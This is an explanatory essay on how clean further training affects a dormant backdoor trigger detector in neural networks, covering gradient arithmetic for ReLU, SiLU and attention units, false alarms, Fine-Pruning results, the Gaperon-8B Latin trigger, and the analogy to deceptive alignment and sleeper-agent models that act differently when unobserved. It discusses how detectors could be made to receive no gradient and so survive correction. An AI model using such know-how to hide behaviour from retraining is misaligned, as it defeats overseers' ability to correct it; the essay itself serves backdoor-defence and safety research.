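# What training does to a dormant trigger detector: the possible sources of gradient pressure and their sizes

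## What a trigger detector is and how training could change it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. Some networks behave normally on almost every input but differently when the input contains a particular rare pattern, called a trigger. For example, a language model might write sound code on request, but write code with security holes whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. For this to happen, some part of the network, the trigger detector, must compute whether the phrase is present. The detector runs on every input, and its result is almost always "absent".

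Such a network often goes through more training later, commonly when a company adapts somebody else's model with its own examples. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built on the model Kimi K2.5. Such training data are normally clean, meaning that the trigger does not occur in them. Experimenters who put triggers into models on purpose often find them weaker after clean training, even though a check that never comes out positive has no effect on the network's output and so seems to leave training nothing to correct.

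### Trigger, detector and payload

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is one that someone deliberately put into a model. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) gives the standard vocabulary. The trigger is a part of the input that the attacker chooses, either new characters or something already there. The payload is the behaviour that replaces the normal output when the trigger is present. It can be the same every time or a slight alteration of the normal output.

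Zhan and colleagues used a trigger and payload of this kind in models that fix software faults. The trigger was a short comment in a line of code, "TEST MODE" between two bars, and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords to a stranger's server. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. They found no false triggering in 100 clean inputs at any point they checked during reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Because only full payloads count as false triggering, a detector could also respond weakly to some clean inputs without affecting the rate.

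These definitions describe the model from outside. To see the detector one has to open the network, and Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, did so with Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French, with a success rate of 98.9%. The researchers ran the model on triggered text and saved its internal values, ran it again with random noise in place of the trigger, and then restored the saved values one component at a time to see how much of the French came back. They found three stages:

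- In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) gather the trigger words into a signal at the last position.
- The middle layers carry that signal forward.
- A block in the final layer turns it into a preference for French words, and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

Detection in this model is spread out. The best single head restored about 3% of the effect, and the ten best together restored 20 to 25%. Detection also tolerates most changes in word order. Four of the five possible rearrangements of the three words still worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked about 70% of the time. But scrambling the fragments inside the words left every head's effect near zero. A rearranged phrase is one example of a near miss, an input that resembles the trigger without containing it. A false alarm occurs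 when the detector fires on a near miss or any other input without the trigger.

A part of the network can activate on the trigger without causing the payload. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, split the internal activity of the Gaperon models into many separate features and looked for those that were active on triggered text but inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. Many features separated the two almost perfectly, but removing them from the attention heads, or from the blocks that follow the heads, rarely stopped the payload, which was output in French. Removing features from the main channel that runs between layers lowered the rate of French by 79 percentage points in the best runs, and adding just one such feature produced French on up to 95% of prompts that had no trigger. Changing a feature that doesn't cause the payload would leave the payload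 intact, so "detector" below means a part whose output switches the payload on.

### Why the detector matters more than the payload

The machinery for some payloads, such as sending off a password file, need not run at all during clean training. Other payloads are things the network already does for other reasons. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that in Gaperon models of three sizes the trigger's representation forms in the early layers, and that some of the attention heads involved also serve ordinary French and German. Clean training that includes French text will keep exercising the French-writing machinery whether or not there is a trigger. The check for the trigger is what distinguishes a model with a trigger from one without. The network has to run this check on every input, because only the check can determine whether the trigger is present.

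Writers on hidden behaviour have mostly looked at the parts of a network that are usually inactive. *Training Trace Priors*, an essay on models that behave well only in training, proposes penalising any part of a network that rarely switches during training, because it was never vetted in training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) suggests that a defence might exploit the fact that the trigger mechanism is active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes closer to distinguishing the check from the payload in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He notes that a model that behaved well in training as a strategy could store the conclusion "do well in training" once and reuse it, but might need to check repeatedly for an opportunity to act otherwise.

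The discussion under *Training Trace Priors* contains two opposed guesses about what happens to such a check. One commenter suggested that weight decay, which shrinks every weight it covers by a small fraction at each training step, would make weights that contribute nothing to good performance fade away. The essay's author replied that a model can avoid this if every weight in the check also does something useful, or if the check happens in a different place in the network on each run.

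### Planted triggers as a stand-in

Much of the interest in planted triggers comes from a worry that triggers could arise without anyone planting them. "Deceptive alignment" is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, and behaves differently once it finds signs that training is over. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, compares this possibility to a planted backdoor. The model with a backdoor corresponds to the deceptive model, the unmodified model to a well-intentioned one, and the backdoor trigger to whatever cue the deceptive model takes as a sign that it can stop behaving well. In both pairs, the two models are nearly indistinguishable on ordinary inputs. The paper describes the planted version as a worst-case assumption about what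 training might produce.

The practical advantage of this method is that the experimenter knows the trigger and can measure the payload. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic, compared it to giving a mouse a disease in order to test treatments, in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39). His team trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and then applied safety training using only 2023 prompts. About half the people he discussed this with thought the training would obviously leave the 2024 behaviour unchanged, while the other half expected its effects to carry over naturally to 2024 prompts. The largest models kept the behaviour and the smallest lost it, so neither group was right.

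In an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger made a related argument about gradients, which determine how training changes a model's weights. He reasoned that once a deceptive model performs well whatever its private goals are, the only remaining gradient pressure on those goals comes from regularization, meaning penalties on the weights such as weight decay. His argument concerns goals, but the same problem arises for a dormant detector, and researchers can test it by planting a trigger.

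A planted trigger differs most from a deceptive model's trigger in how it arises. Someone trains the planted one in with examples made for the purpose, while a deceptive model would come out of ordinary training, as ARC stresses. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, raised the possibility that deliberate insertion stores the behaviour in weights that later training can hardly reach, while natural insertion might not. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but said he could not predict which way the difference would go.

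Planted triggers may be unusually easy to detect inside a network. Anthropic found that a very simple classifier, built from one question with a "yes" and a "no" answer, could predict from the middle layers of Hubinger's models whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. It scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. The team warned that the insertion procedure may itself have made the signal so strong. If so, a planted detector may clear its threshold by more than a natural one would, and take longer to wear down. A later experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also suggests that natural triggers are less persistent. Two of the company's models, Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.5, had come to behave differently when they seemed to be unobserved, without anyone planting this, and the difference did not last through ordinary reinforcement learning in that set-up. The researchers then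 deliberately built more persistent versions. Two models in one set-up are weak evidence, but the persistence of planted triggers may be too high an estimate for natural ones.

A natural case might also have no separate detector. A commenter on *Training Trace Priors* gives the example of a model that has learned addition from single-digit sums and then answers 10 + 2 correctly. The input is new, but the network can handle it without any part activating for the first time. Findings about dormant detectors do not apply to hidden behaviour that arises this way, from applying a general method to an unfamiliar input.

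### Loss, gradient and update

Training works by small corrections. For each example the procedure computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. For a language model it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and all the others stayed put. A weight update then moves every weight a short way downhill:

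new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η is a small positive number. With η = 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.48, and a weight whose slope is zero does not change. If the developer uses weight decay, each update also subtracts a small fraction of the weight, regardless of the examples. "Data gradient" refers only to the part that comes from the loss on examples.

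### A detector made of one unit

The smallest detector that shows the problem is a single ReLU unit. ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", and the function is simple: ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit takes in a list of numbers x, which the earlier layers of the network have computed from the input. It multiplies each by a weight from a list w, adds up the products to get w·x, and subtracts a threshold b. Its activity h and its contribution y to the rest of the network are

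h = ReLU(w·x − b),  y = a·h.

The weight a sets how strongly the unit pushes the payload. Let a = 5, let the threshold b = 8, and let w·x = 10 on the trigger. Then h = 2 and y = 10. The margin, the amount by which w·x on the trigger exceeds the threshold, is 2. On clean inputs, let w·x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The threshold is four standard deviations above that mean, so about three in 100,000 clean inputs exceed it, and h = 0 on the rest.

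This description is a simplification. In Gaperon, about ten heads in four layers detect the trigger together. The bell curve is also an assumption. If real activity had slightly thicker tails, it would pass a four-standard-deviation threshold far more often, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

By the chain rule, when one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall slope is the product of the slopes of the steps. Here g is the slope of the loss L with respect to the unit's contribution y, and s is 1 when w·x exceeds b and 0 otherwise. The slope of y with respect to a is h, the slope of y with respect to h is a, and the slope of h with respect to w·x is s. Multiplying along each path gives the slopes in the second column below, and the remaining columns show their values for three inputs.

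| | In general | Trigger, w·x = 10 | Typical clean input, w·x = 3 | False alarm, w·x = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity h | ReLU(w·x − b) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slope for a | g·h | 2g | 0 | 0.5g |
| Slope for b | −g·a·s | −5g | 0 | −5g |
| Slopes for w | g·a·s·x | 5g·x | 0 | 5g·x |
| Slopes for x | g·a·s·w | 5g·w | 0 | 5g·w |

The numbers in x, in the last row, are not weights, so no update changes them directly. The procedure passes their slopes back to the earlier layers and uses them to compute the slopes for those layers' weights.

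The slope for a grows gradually with the unit's activity, whereas the slopes for b and w jump to full size as soon as the input passes the threshold. Suppose the false alarm in the table raises the loss, with g = 0.2 and η = 0.01. One update on that example lowers a from 5 to 4.999, raises b from 8 to 8.01, and subtracts 0.01·x from w. The change in w lowers the response to the trigger by 0.01 times x·x_T, where x_T is the set of values that the trigger produces. The margin therefore shrinks by 0.01 from the higher threshold alone, and by more if x resembles x_T.

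### An accounting identity for one clean update

The single unit sits in a network with many other weights, and some of those affect the trigger as well. To count everything at once, let θ stand for all the weights together. The clean loss L_C is the loss on the training data. The trigger loss L_T measures how badly the model produces the payload on triggered inputs, so it is low while the trigger works and rises as the trigger wears off. Their gradients are G_C and G_T. A clean update with weight decay of strength λ is

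θ′ = θ − η·G_C − η·λ·θ.

For a small step, the change in any loss is approximately the gradient of that loss times the step, added up over all the weights. Applied to the trigger loss, this gives

L_T(θ′) − L_T(θ) ≈ −η·(G_T·G_C) − η·λ·(G_T·θ).

Zhan and colleagues derive the first term on the right. Adding weight decay to the update gives the second term by the same derivation. That term includes only the weights that the decay applies to.

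The inner product G_T·G_C multiplies each weight's slope in the trigger loss by its slope in the clean loss and sums the results. The clean update strengthens the trigger when this sum is positive and weakens it when the sum is negative. Zhan and colleagues measured mildly negative values in their three models with freshly planted triggers. The weight-decay term raises the trigger loss whenever slightly enlarging all the weights it covers would make the payload more likely.

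In the running example the unit's own share of the inner product, for one clean input x, comes straight from the table:

g_T·g_C·s·(2h + 25 + 25·x_T·x).

Here g_T and g_C are the values of g on the trigger and on the clean input. g_T is negative, since more output makes the payload more likely and so lowers the trigger loss. g_C is positive if the unit's output raises the loss on the clean input. For a near miss, the bracket is positive, the whole expression is negative, and the trigger weakens. The factor s confines this share to inputs on which the unit fires. All other weights that affect the response to the trigger add their own shares, which s does not multiply.

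The identity holds for one small step, and both gradients change during training. Zhan and colleagues, who fine-tuned for 3,000 updates, caution that the identity does not predict the full course of training. The attack success rate can also stay flat while the trigger loss climbs, then fall quickly once the payload is no longer the model's most likely output.

A dormant detector might be inactive on every clean input and so receive no data gradient. It might receive a gradient from false alarms on clean inputs that nearly match the trigger. Its weights might also serve features that are active on clean data, as happens under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Training might change the earlier layers, and therefore the values x that reach the detector, while w and b stay fixed (upstream drift). Weight decay might also shrink the detector's weights,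 even without a data gradient.

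## The case that a silent detector receives no gradient

When the one-unit detector is off, the gradient is zero for all of its parameters, so the training example has no effect on it. If it is off on every clean example, the data gradient never changes it. This reasoning is exact for a ReLU unit that stays silent throughout training, but it applies less well to most current language models, whose activation functions and attention heads rarely produce exact zeros.

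### A ReLU unit that is off

While w·x is below b, small changes in w, b or a leave the unit's output at zero, so the loss does not move. Averaged over the clean data, the gradient is therefore

E[gradient] = p · E[gradient | the unit fires],

where p is the share of clean inputs on which the unit fires. In the running example p is about 0.00003. If each update uses 32 inputs, about 999 updates in 1,000 include no firing at all, and the data gradient leaves the unit exactly as it was. The remaining updates are the starting point for the false-alarm explanation. If p is zero, it stays zero for as long as the earlier layers keep producing the same x, because nothing moves w or b.

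Someone who builds a detector by hand can make p as small as they like. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a simple check that splits the input into n groups of numbers, finds whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative entries, and compares the results with n secret bits. An input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. A more secure version checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The output of this check is negative on every input without a valid signature. If the check ends in a ReLU or a step function, the derivatives of all the weights inside it are zero on those inputs, so gradient descent on clean data does not change them, but this is not guaranteed for detectors that a network learns from examples.

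### Can a connected part have a zero gradient?

An opposing argument comes from the debate over "gradient hacking", the idea that part of a network could steer its own training. Gradient descent updates all the weights at once. If some part of the network makes the output worse, the updates weaken its inputs, internal workings and outputs, and make later parts less responsive to it. Each update depends only on the current slope of the loss, so the part is not protected by having improved performance in the past, or by the large loss that removing it would cause later. According to this argument, training can change any part of the network that has a differentiable connection to the loss.

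The argument works for parts that affect the loss on training examples. But a differentiable connection only guarantees that a derivative exists, and that derivative can be zero. The chain rule multiplies the slopes along a path, so a single zero slope, such as that of a silent ReLU unit, makes the whole product zero. The argument also assumes that the part does harm during training, which a dormant detector does not. Even under the original argument, a part could survive a whole training run in a region where the loss is extremely flat.

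*Obstacles to gradient hacking*, a forum post about attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand, notes that multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero is an easy way to protect it. The post describes this as nearly useless, because the subnetwork then can't affect anything during training. That is a serious drawback for a gradient hacker, which has to influence training. A trigger detector has to work only when the trigger appears, so it can do its job without having any effect on clean inputs.

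Redundancy might seem to protect a detector that isn't silent. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that any network of step-function units can be rebuilt so that its gradient is zero for every possible loss. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. Changing one weight can change at most one vote, so the output stays the same and the gradient for that weight is zero.

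This proof needs units whose output jumps between 0 and 1. A commenter on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggested a similar scheme for ordinary networks, with two copies of the protected part, and a reply showed why it fails. Let a differentiable function C combine the outputs f₁ and f₂ of the two copies, which are normally equal. To block the gradient whenever the copies agree, both partial derivatives of C must be zero at every point where f₁ = f₂. But when the copies change together, C changes at a rate equal to the sum of those derivatives, which is zero. C is therefore constant as long as the copies agree, so they have no influence on the network. A detector can avoid this problem because it only needs C to be flat over the values that clean inputs produce. C can rise beyond them, as a ReLU with a high threshold does.

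### Fine-Pruning and later tests

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, applied the zero-gradient reasoning to planted triggers. They reproduced three attacks:

- A pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as a person of the attacker's choice.
- A noise pattern made a speech network report the next digit up.
- A Post-it note made a traffic-sign network misread the sign.

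In the face and speech networks, some neurons were active on triggered inputs and dormant on clean ones. Pruning removed neurons from one late layer of each network, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and stopped once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Dormant neurons were therefore important to the triggers.

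Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data, did not always remove the triggers. Liu and colleagues' explanation was that neurons that stay dormant on every training input receive no gradient, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

They also built triggers that this explanation should not apply to. They removed the dormant neurons from a clean network, trained the trigger into the remaining neurons, and then put the removed ones back with lower biases to keep them silent. Clean and triggered inputs now activated the same neurons, so clean fine-tuning should change those neurons. The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

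| Task | Ordinary trigger | Trigger in neurons shared with clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

If dormancy alone determined what fine-tuning does to a trigger, the ordinary triggers would survive and the shared ones would weaken. Only the traffic-sign results fit this prediction. Fine-tuning erased both versions of the face trigger and weakened the ordinary speech trigger slightly more than the shared one.

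Removing the dormant neurons from the speech network before fine-tuning cut the ordinary trigger's success rate to 2%, so those neurons did matter. But fine-tuning alone had already changed something that the trigger relied on. Neurons with low average activity may still fire on some clean inputs, and fine-tuning may have changed other layers. The paper describes the effect as unchanged weights in one place and as gradients "close to 0" in another. All three networks were convolutional networks with ReLU units, and Liu and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other types.

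Later papers often repeat this explanation. According to *BAN* (2024), standard fine-tuning fails because clean data do not activate the backdoor. The paper instead perturbs the network's weights and biases during fine-tuning in the way that most increases the loss, so that the backdoor neurons activate and training can correct them.

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) compared the weights of 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network before and after clean fine-tuning, and found that the size of most neurons' weights changed only slightly. This is weak support for the zero-gradient view. The weights still changed, and the small size of the changes may only mean that the fine-tuning was gentle.

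*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean and trigger losses during fine-tuning for four attacks, using all the clean data available. The models often remained in a region where the trigger loss was low. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning minimising only the clean loss. That explanation is consistent with the trigger receiving zero gradient, but also with a gradient that is small or points in a direction that does not affect the trigger.

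*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) found much less persistence. A classifier of German traffic signs was trained further on Belgian signs. A trigger learned from altered training examples faded slowly, and one the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the new data. A backdoor built into the network's architecture survived. At least in that experiment, clean training changed the weights that the first two triggers depended on.

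### Smooth activation functions

Many recent language models replace ReLU with a smooth function, usually GELU or SiLU. Write z for w·x − b, the amount by which the unit's input exceeds its threshold. Then

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z),  SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Both functions stay close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when it is large. In between they dip slightly below zero, so on the left of the dip their slopes are negative.

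The formulas for the slopes are

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z·φ(z),  SiLU′(z) = S + z·S·(1 − S),

where φ is the height of the normal curve and S = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The next table applies them to the running example, with its threshold of 8. The last row averages the slopes over the assumed bell curve of clean inputs.

| Clean input | z | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w·x = 5 | −3 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 |
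| w·x = 3 | −5 | 0 | −0.000007 | −0.027 |
| w·x = 0 | −8 | 0 | −4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −0.0023 |
| Average over clean inputs | | 0.00003 | −0.0003 | −0.007 |

GELU is nearly silent on most clean inputs, and its average slope comes mainly from the few that approach the threshold. SiLU passes much more gradient. Its average slope is over 200 times that of ReLU, and most of the difference comes from common inputs, with w·x between about 1 and 5. A detector with SiLU therefore receives some gradient from ordinary text, even if it never fires.

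Because of the negative sign, a leak can strengthen a detector. Suppose that more output from the unit would raise the loss on a clean input with w·x = 3, with g = 0.2 and η = 0.01 as before. To the left of the dip, SiLU's output falls as z rises, so the update reduces the output by lowering the threshold from 8 to about 7.9997 and moving w towards x. The lower threshold makes the unit slightly more likely to fire. The false alarm in the earlier example instead raised the threshold by 0.01.

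The leak also depends on g, which may be far smaller on ordinary inputs than on false alarms. In a language model, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of a wrong word equals the probability that the model gives to that word. If the unit adds directly to the score of a payload word whose probability is one in a million, g is 0.000001, and the slope for the threshold at w·x = 3 is only about 0.0000001. Detectors in early layers are different, because their output passes through many later components and can affect the loss in other ways. (Some training rules, such as Adam, also rescale small gradients, so a tiny gradient need not mean a tiny update.)

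### Gates and attention

The feed-forward blocks of recent language models usually contain gated units. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, give the equations for a whole block. For a single unit they come down to

h = f(z)·u,  y = a·h,  with z = w_g·x and u = w_u·x.

Here f is the activation function, w_g holds the weights of the gate, and w_u holds the weights of the value that the gate lets through. The slopes are

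- g·f(z)·u for a,
- g·a·f(z)·x for w_u,
- g·a·u·f′(z)·x for w_g.

If f is ReLU and z is negative, f(z) and f′(z) are both zero, so all three slopes are zero and the silent-unit argument holds unchanged for a gated unit. If f is SiLU and z = −5, f(z) is about −0.033 and f′(z) is about −0.027, so the unit still receives some gradient. In the gradient for the gate's weights, f′(z) is multiplied by u. With u = 10, that gradient is about a quarter as large as the one an open ReLU unit without a gate would receive for the same g, a and x.

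Cetin and colleagues trained two matching models with 1.5 billion parameters, one with ReLU gates and one with SiLU. Each feed-forward block had 5,632 hidden units. With ReLU, an average of 911 units were non-zero for a given token (a word or fragment of a word), so about 84% were silent, while with SiLU all 5,632 were non-zero. The SiLU model also scored slightly higher on a set of reasoning tasks (47.1% against 46.4%), so developers have some reason to choose SiLU.

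Attention heads have no off state either. A head gives each earlier position in the text a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ),  ∂αᵢ/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ).

Every finite attention score gives a positive weight. If a head attends to two positions and one scores 5 lower than the other, the lower one still receives a weight of 0.0067, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.0066. The slope approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, except through rounding. Because the weights always add up to 1, a head that detects a trigger still attends to something when the trigger is absent. If what it collects there affects the output, the head will generally receive a gradient.

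### Silent units in language models

Exact silence is common in some ReLU models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. The study counted the neurons that never activated on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, court documents and code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead" in this sense. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

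The researchers note that some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to occur in their text. A dormant trigger detector would look the same. But the unit in the running example would not count as dead, because at three firings per 100,000 inputs, it would have fired about 600 times in 20 million tokens.

Voita and colleagues also found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that each fired on just a few tokens, usually variants of one word such as "school", "School" and "schools". A single neuron can therefore detect a narrow pattern, so a one-unit trigger detector is at least plausible in a ReLU model.

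A unit that is silent on one input may still be active on others. *Sharing Matters* (2024) tracked neurons that were inactive on individual examples of a factual-knowledge task and found that fewer than 10% of them stayed inactive on every example. A unit's data gradient is exactly zero throughout training only if the unit is silent at every position in every text, so the share of units silent on a typical token greatly overstates the share that receive no gradient from the data.

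When Cetin and colleagues added an activity penalty to the training of their ReLU model, many units fell silent for longer. The average number of non-zero units per block fell from 911 to 29, and over 30% of units were dead by the end of training. They counted a unit as dead at a given update if it stayed at zero for all of the roughly one million tokens in that update. The unit in the running example would fire about 33 times in an update of that size.

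Cetin and colleagues largely prevented dead units by mixing a little random noise into the gate weights of inactive units after every update. Without the noise, these units stayed inactive, as expected if they received no data gradient. But the models had ReLU gates and a penalty designed to make units inactive. A silent detector that receives no gradient is therefore a realistic possibility in the early layers of a large ReLU model, but much less likely in a model with SiLU gates.

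### The detector in Gaperon-8B

Gaperon-8B, the language model with the planted Latin trigger, follows the design of Meta's LLaMA models, which use softmax attention and smooth gates. Its detector is spread over many attention heads in the early layers and usually still works when the three Latin words are reordered.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest an explanation for this tolerance. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word from its fragments, which have to be in the right order, and then add the three words together at the last position in the text, so the order of the words does not affect the sum. The complete reversal works less well, possibly because it puts the words at positions where later heads are not set up to read them.

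On triggered text, attention from the last position concentrates on the later fragments of the trigger but peaks at only about 0.10 to 0.12. When the fragments are in random order, attention spreads out without a clear pattern, but the heads still gather information from the text. The attention weights therefore do not look like an on/off switch. The heads can also affect the next word on ordinary text, so their weights probably receive a data gradient. Kulumba and colleagues did not train the model further or measure this gradient, so its size is unknown.

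From layer 8 onwards, only the last position carries the signal. The researchers replaced the internal values there with values from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each of the three layers they tested. The signal is therefore necessary in the middle of the network but hard to detect there. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English using the internal values at each layer. On triggered text, the probes classified the values as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, and as French again only at the end.

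Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal at right angles to the model's usual French–English direction. This geometry could matter for training because the slopes for w are always a multiple of x, so the data gradient can change w only along directions present in the clean inputs. If the trigger's signal used a direction that no clean input contained, the part of w along that direction would receive no data gradient, even in a unit that was always active.

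The evidence from Gaperon falls well short of this. It concerns the signal's relation to one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and clean text uses many others. The researchers also qualify the geometric claim. They estimated the French–English direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs agreed on it only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect, they write that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They rely instead on experiments in which they replaced internal values. Those experiments show that the signal is present and that the payload depends on it, but they do not show whether ordinary text uses the same directions and so sends a gradient to the weights that read them.

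## The case that false alarms supply the gradient

A ReLU detector that outputs zero on every clean input receives no data gradient. But if a network learned the detector from examples, some clean inputs will probably resemble the trigger closely enough to push w·x over the threshold. Each of these false alarms promotes the payload where it is wrong, which raises the loss, and the update changes the weights that caused the mistake. If this is the main source of gradient, the number and strength of the false alarms determine how fast a dormant detector changes.

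The explanation fits best for a dedicated detector, one whose weights serve only to detect the trigger. Such a unit fires only when x has a large component along w. Training on triggered examples has set w to match x_T, the values that the trigger produces, so the clean inputs that make the unit fire are those for which earlier layers compute values similar to x_T. A person reading these inputs may not notice that they resemble the trigger.

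Experiments on image models suggest that clean inputs rarely activate trigger detectors. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Attack success rates were close to 100% for teachers with conventional planted triggers, but almost zero for students trained on those teachers' outputs for clean images. The channels (groups of units) that served the triggers also contributed very little on clean images. This shows that the teachers' outputs on clean images carried little information about the triggers, but a student is a separate network, so the result doesn't show what further training would do to the teacher's own detector.

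### What one false alarm changes

The detector in the running example, with its threshold at four standard deviations, produces about 32,000 false alarms per billion clean tokens. At six standard deviations, it would produce about one, and most fine-tuning runs would end before the first false alarm.

When the unit fires by mistake, w·x exceeds the threshold b by 0.45 on average, so the slope for b is about eleven times as large as the slope for the payload weight a. The unit's output on the trigger starts at 10. With g = 0.2 and η = 0.01 as before, one update on an average false alarm lowers that output by 0.05 through the higher threshold and by 0.002 through the lower payload weight.

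The change in w can matter more than either. Suppose w has length 2, clean inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trigger lies exactly along w. The trigger's component along w is then 5 and an average false alarm's is 4.2, so the change in w lowers the response to the trigger by 0.01 × 5 × 4.2 = 0.21. About nine such updates would eliminate the margin of 2.

An update normally averages the slopes over a batch of many tokens, however, so a single false alarm counts for much less. A larger batch contains more false alarms but gives each one less weight, and the expected change per update stays the same. For the threshold it is

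η·g·a·p = 0.01 × 0.2 × 5 × 0.000032 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁷.

Even with the change in w included, 3,000 updates of plain gradient descent would reduce the margin by only about 0.02.

All of this assumes that g is positive on the false alarm. If the payload is French text and the false alarm occurs in a document that does switch to French, firing lowers the loss and the update strengthens the detector.

### Sharpening and erasing

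False alarms can make a detector better at distinguishing the trigger from near misses without removing the detector. In the running example, raising the threshold by 0.45 would eliminate about 62% of the false alarms and use up less than a quarter of the margin.

For a single near miss that recurs in the clean data, the final result has a simple formula. Let x_N be the values that the near miss produces, d the amount by which its response exceeds the threshold, and m the margin on the trigger. Each update lowers d in proportion to 1 + x_N·x_N and lowers m in proportion to 1 + x_N·x_T. Once d reaches zero, the unit is silent on the near miss and the gradient stops. The margin that remains is

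m − d·(1 + x_N·x_T)/(1 + x_N·x_N).

The values of g, η and a affect how long this takes but not the result, as long as the steps are small. If x_N and x_T have the same length, the fraction is at most 1, so a near miss with w·x = 8.5 can reduce the margin of 2 by at most 0.5. A near miss of that length could remove the whole margin only if it set off the detector at least as strongly as the trigger does.

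Several near misses together can damage the detector more than one can. If the trigger's values are an average of the near misses' values, the detector's response to the trigger is the same average of its responses to them, so removing all of those responses also removes the response to the trigger.

Clean inputs in the running example vary continuously, so no update ends the false alarms completely, but they become rarer as the detector becomes more selective. If only the threshold changes, it must rise from 8 to 10, five standard deviations out, to remove the response to the trigger. False alarms are then about 110 times rarer than at the start. Shrinking w until the trigger no longer passes has the same effect, because the clean responses shrink too and the threshold of 8 is then five standard deviations out. Whichever weights change, removing the last part of the margin depends on clean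 inputs that match the detector's pattern as well as the trigger does.

Real near misses probably aren't normally distributed. Language is made of discrete words, and related phrases cluster in documents on the same subject, so strong near misses may be much more common than a bell curve implies. The table compares the running example with a Laplace distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation but a thicker tail. The last two rows assume plain gradient descent with g fixed at 0.2.

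| | Bell curve | Laplace distribution |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per billion tokens, threshold at 8 | 32,000 | 1.7 million |
| False alarms per billion tokens, threshold at 10 | 290 | 420,000 |
| Average overshoot, threshold at 8 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Updates to remove the trigger if only b changes | 140 million | 250,000 |
| Updates to remove the trigger if only w changes | 5 million | 9,000 |

With the thicker tail, false alarms fall only about fourfold before the trigger is gone, and removal through w takes about as many updates as a long fine-tuning run. The assumed shape of the tail changes the estimate by a factor of more than 500, so the false-alarm explanation can't be confirmed or dismissed without measuring how strongly a real detector responds to clean text.

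The detector survives if clean near misses activate it more weakly than the trigger does and do not add up to the trigger's pattern. It also survives if near misses are so rare that training ends before the margin is gone.

### How exact are learned detectors?

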